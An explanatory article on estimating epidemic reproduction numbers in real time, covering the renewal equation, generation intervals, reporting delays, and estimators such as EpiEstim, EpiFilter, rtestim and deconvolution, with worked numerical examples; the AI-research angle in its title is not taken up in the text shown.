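# Estimating epidemic reproduction numbers in real time, and whether the same methods could measure feedback in AI research

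## What the reproduction number is and why its current value is hidden

The reproduction number of an epidemic, written R, is the average number of new infections that one infected person causes under current conditions. The epidemic grows when R is above one and shrinks when R is below one, eventually dying out if R stays there. Epidemiologists have used the number for decades, but it became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments began to consider it in deciding whether to impose or lift restrictions. Milando, Vega Yon and colleagues (2026) report in *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number* that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention publishes weekly estimates of R for COVID-19 and influenza.

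How far R is above one determines how much transmission has to stop before an epidemic starts to decline. Parag, Thompson and Donnelly (2022) point out in *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* that at an R of 2, more than half of all transmission has to stop. In general, the share has to be more than 1 − 1/R, which is about 9% at an R of 1.1 and 80% at an R of 5.

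R starts at R₀, the basic reproduction number, which describes a population where everybody is still susceptible. R then changes as people recover and become immune, adopt new habits or live under new rules, and health agencies want to see those changes as they happen. Nobody can observe R directly, so analysts have to infer it from counts of infections, but the counts they have are late and incomplete.

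### From past infections to today's

Someone who catches a disease today will pass it on over the following days. The generation interval is the time between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Because it varies, analysts describe it with a distribution, w, whose entries give the share of onward infections that happen one day later, two days later and so on. The entries add up to one. People rarely observe the moment of infection, so analysts often estimate w from the serial interval, the time from one person's first symptoms to the first symptoms of the person they infected. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) uses a serial interval for influenza in Japanese households with a mean of 2.85 days and a standard deviation of 0.93 days.

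The renewal equation ties the generation interval to R. Demographers had it first: to get this year's births, take the mothers born in each past year, multiply by the births expected from women of that age, and add everything up. With infections in place of births, and time since infection in place of age, it becomes

$$E[I_t] = R_t \, \Lambda_t, \qquad \Lambda_t = w_1 I_{t-1} + w_2 I_{t-2} + w_3 I_{t-3} + \dots$$

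Here I is the number of new infections on a given day, E[I] is its expected value, and Λ is the total infectiousness, meaning past infections weighted by the generation interval. *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence* (Parag, 2021) describes Λ as a count of the past cases that can still transmit. Multiplying Λ by R gives today's expected infections.

Suppose a disease has a generation interval of at most three days, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the most recent day back, and that infections on the last three days were 100, 110 and 121.

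| Day | Infections | Weight | Contribution to Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 121 | 0.5 | 60.5 |
| Two days ago | 110 | 0.3 | 33.0 |
| Three days ago | 100 | 0.2 | 20.0 |
| Total | | | 113.5 |

If 133 people catch the disease today, R is 133 divided by 113.5, or about 1.17. Stopping roughly 15% of transmission would be enough for new infections to start falling.

Even with perfect data, as in this example, the estimate of R is somewhat uncertain, because the renewal equation gives the expected number of infections and the actual number varies by chance. Analysts often assume Poisson variation, which for a count of 133 means a standard deviation of about 11.5 infections, or about 0.1 in R. One day's count therefore puts R less than two standard deviations above one. An analyst would need more days or more cases to be confident that this epidemic was growing.

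### R and the growth rate

Infections in the example rise by 10% a day. This proportional change per unit of time is the growth rate, and it gives a quick estimate of R. The mean generation interval is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7 days. Compounding 10% daily growth over 1.7 days gives an R of 1.1 to the power 1.7, or about 1.18, compared with 1.17 from the full calculation.

The two answers would agree if everyone infected others exactly 1.7 days after their own infection, because 1.7 days of growth would then be one generation of growth. In the example, half of the onward infections happen after one day. These lead to further infections sooner, which more than makes up for the slow ones, so a slightly lower R is enough to sustain growth of 10% a day. Wallinga and Lipsitch proved more generally that the shortcut gives an upper bound on R in a growing epidemic. How far R is below the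 bound depends on how spread out the generation intervals are. For the 1918 influenza pandemic in US cities, with a growth rate of 0.20 per day, the bound was 1.77. The observed spread of household intervals gave an R of 1.73, and a simple textbook model, which implies a much wider spread, gave 1.57.

This dependence disappears at the threshold between growth and decline. If the number of new infections is the same every day, Λ equals that number whatever the weights are, because the weights add up to one. R is then exactly one, and an R of one is equivalent to a growth rate of zero.

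R and the growth rate can look very different away from the threshold, because R measures growth per generation and the growth rate measures it per day or per year. Wallinga and Lipsitch use the example of hepatitis C, which spread at about 10% a year with a mean generation interval of around 20 years. Its R was 2.9 or 6.8, depending on the formula. The imaginary disease above grows as much in a day as hepatitis C did in a year, but its R is only 1.17. A hospital planning its beds for next week needs the growth rate, while R is the better guide to how much transmission has to stop.

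### Two quantities with the same name

"The number of people one infected person infects" can mean two things, which Fraser (2007) distinguishes in *Estimating Individual and Household Reproduction Numbers in an Emerging Epidemic*. The instantaneous R is the number a person would infect if conditions stayed as they are today. The cohort R, which Fraser calls the case reproduction number, is the average number that people infected on a particular day actually go on to infect, even if conditions change during their illness.

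*A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (Steyn, Parag and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the cohort R matches none of the daily values of the instantaneous R. The instantaneous R is 2 on the first two days and 1 on the third. The weights for the three days after a person becomes a case are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Someone who became a case the day before this stretch therefore causes on average 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 infections on the first day, 2 × 0.5 = 1 on the second and 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 on the third. These add up to a cohort R of 1.75.

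If a lockdown cuts transmission overnight, the instantaneous R drops that day. The cohort R starts to fall some days earlier, because people who caught the disease just before the lockdown spend part of their infectious period under it. Using the cohort R to date the change would therefore put it too early.

A more basic problem for real-time work is that the cohort R of people who caught the disease today depends on infections that have not happened yet. Cauchemez, Boëlle and colleagues (2006), in *Real-time Estimates in Early Detection of SARS*, noted that earlier researchers had estimated R only in retrospect, for periods whose secondary cases had all been detected. The instantaneous R needs only infections up to today, and Gostic, McGough and colleagues (2020), in *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt*, recommend it for near real-time use. From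 here on, R without a qualifier means the instantaneous R.

### From an infection to a row in a database

All of this arithmetic assumed that somebody knew how many people caught the disease today, but in practice nobody does. On 7 October 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported 8,728 confirmed cases of Ebola disease, from data up to 6 October, according to ECDC's *Weekly Communicable Disease Threats Report, Week 41* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's disease control agency. To be counted, a person had to have caught the virus, come to the attention of a clinic or a tracing team, and tested positive, all by 6 October. Someone who caught the virus on 5 October was almost certainly not counted.

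It helps to follow a single infection. Say that a woman catches COVID-19 on 1 March.

A newly infected person feels fine for the first few days. This is the incubation period, the time from infection to first symptoms. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that it averaged 4.69 days for the original strain of the COVID-19 virus in early 2020. Without a correction for people who had not yet fallen ill, the estimate was 3.49 days, so the delays themselves are easy to get wrong. The incubation period makes every case appear later in the data and also spreads cases out. A thousand people infected on the same day will fall ill on many different days, so a sharp peak in infections becomes a broad hump in illnesses.

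If her symptoms start on 6 March, she may still not take a test, perhaps because her symptoms are mild, the testing centre is far away, or the rules restrict tests to hospital patients. Many infections are never recorded for reasons like these, and the share that are recorded as cases is called the ascertainment. It can be tiny. Fraser puts the share of polio infections that lead to disease at around 1 in 200. Low ascertainment does not by itself spoil an estimate of R. Halving all four daily counts in the worked example still gives 1.17, though with less certainty. The estimate can go wrong when the ascertainment changes, because more testing and more transmission both raise the count.

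She takes a test on 8 March. Before the result is reported, the swab has to travel to a laboratory and be processed, and the data has to be entered. Xiong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *A decoupled ensemble framework for real-time nowcasting of COVID-19 case numbers*, list all three steps among the causes of delay. They make her case appear in the data even later and add patterns unrelated to the virus, such as a dip in reports every weekend. Some agencies then release only weekly totals, which are coarse for a disease that passes from person to person in a few days.

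Her case reaches the national database on 11 March, ten days after she was infected and five days after her symptoms began. Either interval can be called the reporting delay, so one has to specify the starting point. If the database records her case under 11 March and an analyst uses that date unadjusted in the renewal equation, the result describes transmission about ten days earlier.

Sorting cases by date of infection puts her back on 1 March, but on 8 March the database does not yet include her case or those of most people infected when she was. This absence of recent events whose reports have not yet arrived is called right truncation. It makes the end of almost any epidemic curve bend downwards. In the worked example, if only 100 of today's 133 infections had reached the database while the earlier days were complete, the division would give 100/113.5, or 0.88, and a growing epidemic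 would appear to be shrinking. According to Xiong and colleagues, recent estimates need 7 to 14 days of further data to settle.

One remedy is a nowcast, an estimate of the present that includes events that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. Because a nowcast guesses at the missing reports, the estimate of R for a given date keeps changing for a while as the real reports come in. A filtered estimate for 1 March uses only the data available up to 1 March, while a smoothed estimate for that date, made later, also uses the data that has arrived since. As Steyn and colleagues note, the smoothed estimate is generally more certain, but only the filtered one exists in real time. A curve of R published after an epidemic is usually smoothed, and it can look much better than the estimates decision-makers had at the time.

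To estimate R from the database, an analyst first chooses a generation interval, a number of days to average over, and an estimator, which is the formula or model that turns infections into R. The analyst then works back from the reports to the days when people caught the disease, and fills in the reports still missing from the most recent days. Gostic and colleagues warn that an error in one of these last two steps can amplify an error in the other, so some software does both in a single model. The analyst should then correct for changes in who takes a test before judging whether R has crossed one, and with how much confidence. Once the late reports arrive, the analyst checks the real-time estimate against the one from the fuller data.

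## Choosing an estimator and its settings

In the worked example, one day's count was too small to show with confidence that the epidemic was growing. A more certain estimate requires data from other days, when R may have been different. The common estimators differ mainly in how they account for this possible change in R. For now, we assume that every infection appears in the data on the day it happens.

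### The Cori method

*A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics* (Cori, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) presents a method that people without much statistical training can run in a spreadsheet or in the EpiEstim package. The method pools data from a recent window, often a week, and assumes R is constant over that window.

The derivation starts with a single day. If the number of infections varies by chance around RΛ according to a Poisson distribution, the probability of seeing a count I is

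$$P(I_t \mid R) = \frac{(R\Lambda_t)^{I_t}\, e^{-R\Lambda_t}}{I_t!}$$

An analyst who already has the count can read this formula the other way round, as the likelihood of each possible value of R. The likelihood is highest at R = I/Λ, the simple division from before. For a window of several days, the analyst multiplies the daily likelihoods together. Leaving out the factors that do not contain R, the product is

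$$R^{\sum I}\; e^{-R\sum \Lambda}$$

where both sums run over the days in the window. All the information about R is now in two totals, the infections in the window and the total infectiousness in the window.

The method is Bayesian, so it also needs a prior, a distribution that describes what values of R are plausible before looking at the counts. Cori and colleagues use a gamma distribution, which is proportional to R^(a−1) e^(−R/b). They set a to 1 and b to 5, which gives a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, the distribution of R after looking at the counts:

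$$R^{\,a+\sum I-1}\; e^{-R\left(1/b+\sum \Lambda\right)}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a+\sum I}{1/b+\sum \Lambda}$$

This is another gamma distribution, so a computer can calculate it exactly, without simulation. When the window contains many infections, a and 1/b have little effect, and the mean is roughly the total infections in the window divided by the sum of Λ over the window.

Suppose the epidemic in the example has been growing by 10% a day for a while, with 56, 62, 68, 75, 83, 91, 100, 110, 121 and 133 infections on the last ten days. The last seven days had 713 infections, and their values of Λ add up to 607.7. The posterior mean of R is (1 + 713)/(0.2 + 607.7), or 1.17, and its standard deviation is √714/607.9, or 0.044. The table compares this estimate with those from shorter windows. The last column gives the 95% credible interval, the range that contains R with 95% probability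 if the model is right.

| Window | Infections | Sum of Λ | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 133 | 113.5 | 1.18 | 0.99 to 1.39 |
| 3 days | 364 | 310.6 | 1.17 | 1.06 to 1.30 |
| 7 days | 713 | 607.7 | 1.17 | 1.09 to 1.26 |

With one day of data the interval still includes one, while three days are enough to exclude it.

The standard deviation as a share of the mean is 1/√(a + ΣI), so the relative precision depends only on the number of infections in the window, not on the generation interval. Cori and colleagues calculate in their web appendix that getting the standard deviation down to 30% of the mean requires at least 11 infections, 20% requires 24, and 10% requires 99. Even with 99 infections, an estimated R of 1.1 would be only about one standard deviation above the threshold of 1.

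"A New Framework and Software to Estimate Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers During Epidemics" recommends waiting to estimate the reproduction number until at least 12 cases have occurred and both a full estimation window and one mean serial interval have passed. For the 1972 smallpox outbreak in Kosovo, which was small and had a serial interval of about three weeks, this meant four weeks without an estimate.

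The prior affects the estimate most when infections are rare. If a window has no infections and its Λ adds up to 0.5, the posterior mean is still above one, at 1/0.7, or 1.43. As Λ shrinks, the estimate climbs towards the prior mean of 5. Some analysts want a high prior because it makes them less likely to declare an epidemic over too early. But it also means that a rise in estimated R at the end of an outbreak may be due to the prior.

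EpiEstim also tends to overestimate R at the start of a series, because infections from before the first recorded day are missing from Λ. The package's manual, *Estimate Time Varying Reproduction Numbers from Epidemic Curves* (MRC-IDE), describes a function that fits exponential growth to the first counts and extends it backwards to estimate those earlier infections. For diseases reported only as weekly totals, *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data* (Nash, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) adds a step that reconstructs daily counts before estimating R.

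### How long the window should be

A longer window makes the estimate more precise because it contains more infections, but slower to respond because it includes older days. Cori and colleagues tried four windows on the 1918 influenza epidemic in Baltimore. One-day windows gave estimates so noisy that a trend was hard to make out. Four-week windows gave a smooth curve, but R fell below one later. They judged one week a good compromise. With that window, R fell below one on day 43 of the data, three days after the city began social distancing.

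Parag points out that a windowed estimate is in effect an average of the daily values of R, weighted by Λ. The estimate therefore lags behind changes in R. Suppose that R falls overnight from 1.2 to 0.8 and that Λ stays about the same. After three days, a seven-day window contains four days at 1.2 and three at 0.8, and the average is about 1.03. The estimate falls below one on the fourth day. With a 28-day window, it takes until the fifteenth day. The lag is longer if R starts far above one and ends up only just below it.

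EpiEstim by convention assigns each estimate to the last day of its window. Gostic and colleagues recommend assigning it to the middle day, so that changes appear on about the right date. The curve then stops half a window before the present, which they argue is an honest way to show how little the data reveals about the last few days. Using the middle day does not help an analyst detect changes sooner, though. Detecting quickly that R has crossed one requires a short window, which only works if there are enough infections each day.

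An analyst can choose the window length by testing how well each option predicts the next day's infections. Many health agencies instead use a week, which averages out differences between weekdays and weekends. For example, the estimates in *Monitoring the reproductive number of COVID-19 in France* use a seven-day window and a serial interval with a mean of 7 days and a standard deviation of 5.2 days. The French analysts smoothed the daily counts before putting them into EpiEstim, so their estimates are smoother than the window length suggests.

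### Working out who infected whom

An older method starts from the people who pass on the disease. If contact tracers knew who infected whom, they could count each person's secondary cases and take the average. In *Different Epidemic Curves for Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, Wallinga and Teunis (2004) do nearly the same thing using only the dates when people fell ill. They consider pairs of cases because there are too many possible chains of infection to consider each one. Even 50 cases allow almost 7 × 10⁸² chains.

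Take the generation interval from the worked example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one, two and three days. Anna falls ill on day 1, Ben on day 3 and Carla on day 4. Ben must have caught the disease from Anna, the only earlier case. Carla could have caught it from Ben, who fell ill one day earlier (weight 0.5), or from Anna, who fell ill three days earlier (weight 0.2). The probability that it was Ben is 0.5/0.7, or 71%, which leaves 29% for Anna. Adding up these probabilities gives Anna 1.29 secondary cases, Ben 0.71 and Carla none.

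The data stops on the day Carla fell ill, so her zero doesn't show that she infected nobody. Her number and Ben's can still rise as new cases arrive. The method has this problem because it estimates the cohort R, by averaging the numbers for people who fell ill on the same day.

The cohort R and the instantaneous R can give very different dates when the generation interval is long. In the Kosovo smallpox outbreak, the cohort R peaked in the week ending on day 15 and the instantaneous R in the week ending on day 38. Both peaks come from the same infections, but the cohort R is dated by when the people who spread the disease fell ill, and the instantaneous R by when the people they infected fell ill.

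The method is better suited to analysing past outbreaks. Wallinga and Teunis applied it to the 2003 outbreaks of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. The outbreaks differed greatly in size and length, but in all four places people who fell ill before the first global alert on 12 March infected roughly three others on average. People who fell ill after the alert infected about 0.7 others on average, or 1.0 in Canada. Much of the difference in size could therefore have come from chance, including a few people who infected more than ten others. Cauchemez and colleagues later adapted the method for real-time use by allowing for secondary cases that have yet to appear.

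### Going from growth to R

Bettencourt and Ribeiro (2008), in *Real Time Bayesian Estimation of the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, derive R from the growth in infections. Their starting point is the SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people. In this model people become infectious immediately and recover at a constant rate. The number of infections then changes from one day to the next approximately as

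$$I_{t+1} = I_t\, e^{(R_t-1)/g}$$

where g is the mean generation interval. Given two counts and g, an analyst can solve for R. The original version then updates the estimate with each new count, using the last posterior as the next prior.

Bettencourt and Ribeiro wanted to watch for bird flu adapting to humans, so their model also included infections from animals. Even when they assumed that every human case in Vietnam came from another person, their 95% interval for R was only 0.26 to 0.77. They assumed a single R for the whole epidemic so far and treated counts outside the predicted range as a warning that something had changed. This makes sense for an alarm, but as old data accumulates, the estimate of R becomes slow to change. Later versions of the method let R vary from day to day.

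A more lasting problem is that the SIR model implies an exponential distribution of generation intervals, in which very short intervals are the most common. Few diseases fit this distribution, because an infected person usually takes some time to become infectious. The formula therefore underestimates R in a growing epidemic, as the textbook model did for the 1918 influenza pandemic.

### Three estimators on the same epidemic

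Gostic and colleagues compared the three methods on a simulated epidemic with a known R. They used an SEIR model, which adds to the SIR model a stage in which people are infected but not yet infectious. On average, people spent four days in that stage and four days infectious. The researchers set the reproduction number, before accounting for growing immunity, to start at 2.0, drop to 0.8 to represent restrictions, and rise to 1.15 to represent their partial lifting. They ended the series at day 150, before the epidemic ended, to imitate a real-time analysis. The estimators received every infection without delay, and the window was one day.

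The Cori method followed the instantaneous R closely, including the abrupt changes. It was weakest at the start of the series, where its estimates were too high because earlier infections were missing from the data.

The Wallinga and Teunis method showed each change too early, as the cohort R does even with perfect data, but moving the curve later by the mean generation interval mostly corrects this. The more serious failure was that the estimates fell towards zero at the end of the data, because the secondary cases had not happened yet. With the generation interval in this test, only about 59% of a person's onward infections happen within eight days, so a true R of 1.15 would appear as about 0.68 for people infected eight days before the cutoff.

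A version of the Bettencourt and Ribeiro method that let R vary gave estimates that were clearly too low while R was high, and it was also wrong around the times when R changed. According to its formula, the method should estimate a true R of 2.0 as 1.83 during steady growth with this generation interval. The error is much smaller near the threshold of R = 1, where the method should estimate 1.15 as 1.14 and 0.8 as 0.79.

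Based on this test, Gostic and colleagues recommend the Cori method for real-time use. The conditions were favorable, since EpiEstim had complete counts and the exact generation interval underlying the data. Gostic and colleagues warn that estimates from real data will be less accurate. The test is stronger evidence against the other two methods, because both gave inaccurate estimates even under ideal conditions.

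### Replacing the window

A window gives every day inside it full use and ignores every day outside it. This is convenient, but there is no reason to think that a count from six days ago is fully relevant and one from eight days ago is worthless. EpiFilter, the method that Parag developed, instead assumes that R drifts a little each day:

$$R_t = R_{t-1} + \eta\sqrt{R_{t-1}}\;\varepsilon_t$$

Here ε is random noise with a standard deviation of one, and η sets how fast R can drift. When η is 0.1, the value Parag uses in simulations, an R of one typically changes by about 0.1 a day.

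Each day, the calculation spreads out yesterday's distribution of R to allow for drift, then multiplies it by the Poisson likelihood of today's count. This gives the filtered estimate, in which older counts lose influence gradually instead of dropping out suddenly. A second pass works backwards from the latest day and revises each earlier estimate using later counts, which gives the smoothed estimate. The analyst has to choose η instead of a window, and the trade-off is similar. A larger η makes the curve respond faster but also makes it jumpier.

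Parag simulated 200 epidemics in each of several scenarios, many of them with long stretches of few cases. The mean squared error of EpiFilter's estimates of R was typically 2 to 10 times lower than that of the next best method, and the estimates reverted to the prior much more slowly when cases ran out. However, these were smoothed estimates, which also used later data, while EpiEstim used only past data. Smoothed and filtered estimates are identical on the latest day of a series, so an analyst should not expect the same advantage when estimating today's R. Parag's forecasts of the next day's infections are a fairer comparison, because both methods used only past data. EpiFilter's forecasts were slightly worse than those from a version of EpiEstim whose window was chosen to forecast well.

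Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *rtestim*, fit the whole curve of R at once with a technique called trend filtering. Without smoothing, the best fit on each day would be I/Λ, so they add a penalty for changes in the logarithm of R. The software looks for the curve that best balances fitting the counts against keeping the penalty small. In the simplest version, the penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute daily changes.

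Because the penalty uses absolute values, the curve can stay flat for weeks and then jump. If log R has to fall by 0.6, one drop of 0.6 adds as much to the penalty as six drops of 0.1. If the penalty used squares, the single drop would add 0.36 and the six small ones only 0.06 in total, so the sudden effect of a lockdown would appear as a gradual decline. Other versions produce a curve made of straight lines or smooth arcs. To set the size of the penalty, the software leaves out some of the days, predicts them from the rest, and keeps the setting that predicts best.

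In 800 simulated epidemics, rtestim was generally at least as accurate as EpiEstim, EpiFilter and another Bayesian method, EpiLPS. It did especially well for simulated measles, which had fewer cases. EpiLPS matched or beat it in some larger epidemics where the counts varied more than a Poisson distribution allows. The comparison favoured rtestim because Liu and colleagues tuned it automatically to each epidemic but ran the other methods on standard settings, and because they judged accuracy over almost the entire curve. Hiding days in the middle of a series tests how well a method fills gaps between known counts, which is easier than estimating R on the last day. Goldwasser's *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) addresses this with a new method, ConvRt, which adds extra smoothing to the most recent part of the curve.

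### When the generation interval is wrong

All of these methods need a generation interval, and early in an outbreak the available estimate of it may be poor. In the worked example, the correct weights have a mean of 1.7 days. Suppose one analyst puts all the weight on the first day, giving a mean of 1 day, and another moves every weight one day later, giving a mean of 2.7 days. The table shows their estimates of the reproduction number when infections rise from 121 to 133 in the usual pattern, stay level, or fall at the same pace, from 110 to 100.

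| Infections | Too short (mean 1 day) | Correct (mean 1.7 days) | Too long (mean 2.7 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising 10% a day | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.29 |
| Level | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Falling 9% a day | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Using too long a generation interval pushes the estimate of R away from one, because it compares today's infections with those from further back, when the numbers were more different. Too short an interval pulls the estimate towards one. When infections are level, the length of the interval does not affect the estimate. Gostic and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, with the largest errors at values of R far from one. An analyst who uses the wrong interval may therefore be right that the epidemic is growing but misjudge how much transmission must be prevented to stop the growth.

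This protection is weaker when infections have just changed direction. Suppose infections go from 100 to 110 to 121, and then to 115 today. The correct weights give an R of 1.01, the short interval gives 0.95 and the long one gives 1.11. The three analysts disagree about whether R has fallen below one, and will date the crossing differently.

EpiEstim can allow for uncertainty in the interval by repeating the calculation with many plausible ones. When Cori and colleagues did this for Baltimore, with mean intervals from 1 to 4.2 days, the median estimates of R moved by 3% or less and the credible intervals became wider. But this does not help if the whole range is centred on the wrong value. That can happen when analysts substitute the serial interval for the generation interval, since the two usually differ in spread. For COVID-19, the serial interval can even be negative, because some people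 fall ill before the person who infected them. The true interval can also change during an epidemic. If sick people start to isolate, they infect fewer people late in their illness and the interval gets shorter, so an analyst who keeps using the old interval will be using one that is too long.

### Which method to use

For a current estimate in an epidemic with plenty of cases, the Cori method is a good default. It is fast enough to run with several windows. If the estimate of R is below one with a two-week window but not with a three-day window, the answer depends on the window. When cases are few, EpiFilter makes better use of older data, and it is worth checking how much the result changes with η.

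Someone studying an epidemic afterwards can use all the data, so EpiFilter's smoothed estimates or rtestim are better choices. The version of rtestim that fits flat stretches and jumps helps date a sudden change, though it may show a jump where the real change was gradual. The Wallinga and Teunis method best suits questions about people, such as whether children infected more people than adults did. The Bettencourt and Ribeiro method in its current form is hard to recommend unless the generation interval is close to exponential.

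Changing the estimator may not help when the counts combine groups that rarely mix. Clancey and Lofgren (2025), in *Time-varying reproductive number estimation for practical application in structured populations*, simulated two connected populations based on a COVID-19 outbreak in a small university town. When they ignored this division, EpiEstim's estimates fell below one before the true R did. An analyst in such a town would do well to look at students and other residents separately before announcing that the epidemic is shrinking.

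## Working back from reports to dates of infection

The estimates so far assumed that infections appear in the data immediately. Real reports come later, so EpiEstim's curve of R lags by roughly the mean delay from infection to report. Huisman, Scire and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation and worldwide monitoring of the effective reproductive number of SARS-CoV-2*, noticed such a lag in Austria's official COVID-19 estimates. It arose because the Austrian agency treated the day of confirmation as the day of infection.

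The lag depends on which event the data record. Huisman and colleagues estimated R for 170 countries, taking the delays for nearly all of them from earlier studies. The lags in the table are the sum of their incubation period and their delays from first symptoms to each event, assuming that the two are independent.

| Event in the data | Mean time since infection (days) | Standard deviation (days) |
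|---|---|---|
| First symptoms | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| Hospital admission | 10.4 | 5.3 |
| Confirmed case | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| Death | 20.3 | 7.6 |

The lateness is easy to correct, but the blur that comes from variation in the delays is much harder to undo.

Suppose 100 people catch a disease on day 10 and nobody catches it on any other day. Half of them appear in the data after one day and half after three, so the mean delay is two days. The analyst sees 50 reports on day 11 and 50 on day 13, and wants to recover the 100 infections on day 10.

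### Moving the reports back

The simplest remedy is to shift the curve back by the mean delay. This gives 50 infections on day 9, 50 on day 11 and none on day 10. The average date is right, but the shift doesn't remove the spread caused by varying delays.

The blur can make an effect appear before its cause. Suppose instead that infections stay at 100 a day through day 10 and drop to 50 a day from day 11, when a lockdown starts. Reports then fall to 75 on days 12 and 13 and to 50 on day 14. If we shift the reports back two days, infections seem to start falling on day 10, the day before the lockdown.

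Shifting the estimates of R instead of the reports has the same problem. The Wallinga and Teunis method needs a smaller shift, because the cohort R changes earlier than the instantaneous R. Gostic and colleagues point out that when the method uses dates of first symptoms, the remaining lag is roughly the incubation period minus the generation interval. For COVID-19, Huisman and colleagues use an incubation period of 5.3 days and a serial interval of 4.8 days. Using the serial interval in place of the generation interval gives a lag of about half a day.

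Another remedy gives each case its own delay, which looks more realistic. For every report, the analyst draws a delay at random from the known distribution and subtracts it from the report date. About half of the 50 reports on day 11 move back one day, to day 10, and the rest move back three days, to day 8. The reports on day 13 split the same way between days 12 and 10. This gives about 25 infections on day 8, 50 on day 10 and 25 on day 12.

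The reconstructed infections are more spread out than the reports, with a standard deviation of 1.4 days instead of one. The original delay spread the infections out once, and the random delays spread them out again. Statisticians call this backward convolution. It also smooths away weekend dips, so the curve may look better than the shifted one, but Gostic and colleagues warn that it flattens real peaks and valleys too and can delay detecting a change in R.

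Random subtraction mistakenly treats days 8 and 10 as equally likely infection dates for a case reported on day 11. They would be equally likely only if the same number of people had caught the disease on each day. The method does not use the absence of reports on day 9, which is strong evidence that nobody caught the disease on day 8.

### Deconvolution

Deconvolution tries to undo the blur by looking for the infections that would best explain all the reports together. The usual algorithm, Richardson–Lucy, starts from a guess and improves it in rounds:

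$$I_j^{\text{new}} = \frac{I_j}{q_j} \sum_i m_{i-j}\, \frac{D_i}{E_i}$$

Here I is the current guess for infections on day j, D is the number of reports on day i, and E is the number of reports expected on day i under that guess. m is the probability of a delay of i − j days between infection and report. q is the probability that an infection on day j is reported within the period the data cover. It allows for reports that have not yet arrived, and equals one throughout this example.

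If the first guess is the result of the random subtraction, it predicts 12.5 reports on day 9, 37.5 on day 11, 37.5 on day 13 and 12.5 on day 15. The actual numbers are 0, 50, 50 and 0. Infections on day 10 lead to reports on days 11 and 13, and on both days the actual count is 1.33 times the prediction, so the algorithm multiplies the 50 infections on day 10 by 1.33. Infections on day 8 lead to reports on days 9 and 11, where the ratios are 0 and 1.33, so the algorithm multiplies them by the average, 0.67.

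| | Day 8 | Day 10 | Day 12 | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 25.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 4.8 |
| After one round | 16.7 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 2.9 |
| After two rounds | 10.0 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| After three rounds | 5.6 | 88.9 | 5.6 | 0.8 |

With more rounds, the estimate for day 10 would get ever closer to 100. According to *Reconstructing COVID-19 incidences from positive RT-PCR tests by deconvolution*, the algorithm minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the actual reports differ from the predicted ones.

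The first guess matters because the algorithm only multiplies each day's count, so a day that starts at zero stays at zero. The shifted curve has no infections on day 10, so starting from it could never lead to the right answer. Huisman and colleagues do start from a shifted curve, but they fill the gaps at its ends with the first and last observed counts.

Running the algorithm until the fit is perfect causes trouble, because real counts contain noise and the estimated infections must then explain the noise too. Suppose that infections are level at 100 a day, with the same delays as before, and that one day has 90 reports instead of 100 by chance. If infections were at 100 until then, the only curve that fits exactly has 80 infections the day before the dip, 120 two days after that, then 80, then 120, and so on without end, with 100 on the days in between.

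Analysts therefore stop the algorithm early. Huisman and colleagues stop it when the mismatch in the last column of the table falls below one, or after 100 rounds. They calculate the mismatch by dividing each day's squared difference between predicted and actual reports by the predicted number, then averaging over all days (here, days 9 to 15). Poisson variation alone would produce a mismatch of about one, so a closer fit would mostly reflect noise. In the example, this rule stops the algorithm after three rounds, with 11 of the 100 infections still assigned to the wrong days.

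A wrong delay distribution is harder to notice. If the analyst assumes delays of two and four days instead of one and three, the best fit is 100 infections on day 9. That date is a day too early, but it predicts exactly the reports that came in, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. Gostic and colleagues warn that when the assumed delay is badly off, deconvolution gives a falsely precise date for a change in R.

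### The Swiss pipeline

Huisman and colleagues built deconvolution into a two-step method, which became the official source of R estimates for COVID-19 in Switzerland. The first step removes weekday patterns and other noise from the reports by fitting a smooth curve over 21 days at a time, then deconvolves the smoothed reports. The second step estimates R from the resulting infection estimates, using EpiEstim with a three-day window.

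EpiEstim treats the reconstructed infections as exact counts, so its uncertainty interval alone would be too narrow. The pipeline therefore also measures how far the reports scatter around the smooth curve, shuffles these deviations in blocks of about ten days to make 100 alternative datasets, and repeats the analysis on each. The published interval covers both the variation among these 100 results and EpiEstim's interval. The two intervals differed most when cases were numerous, as in October 2020, when EpiEstim's was very narrow.

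In tests on simulated epidemics, the pipeline did better than a fixed shift. It never placed R significantly above one when the true value was below one, and it placed R significantly below one when the true value was above only at two time points, in some of the simulations. An error of up to two days in the mean delay made little difference, but with an error of five or ten days the true R fell outside the interval much more often.

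Delays can also change during an epidemic, for example when health offices are overwhelmed. For Switzerland the team used the 300 most recently recorded delays instead of a fixed distribution, and used the date of first symptoms where they had it. On most days this made little difference, but on some it changed R by as much as 20%. Scire, Huisman and colleagues (2023) built a software package, *estimateR*, based on the pipeline, and simulated delays that slowly grew or shrank. When they assumed a constant delay, the estimates were accurate only while the true delay was close to the assumed one.

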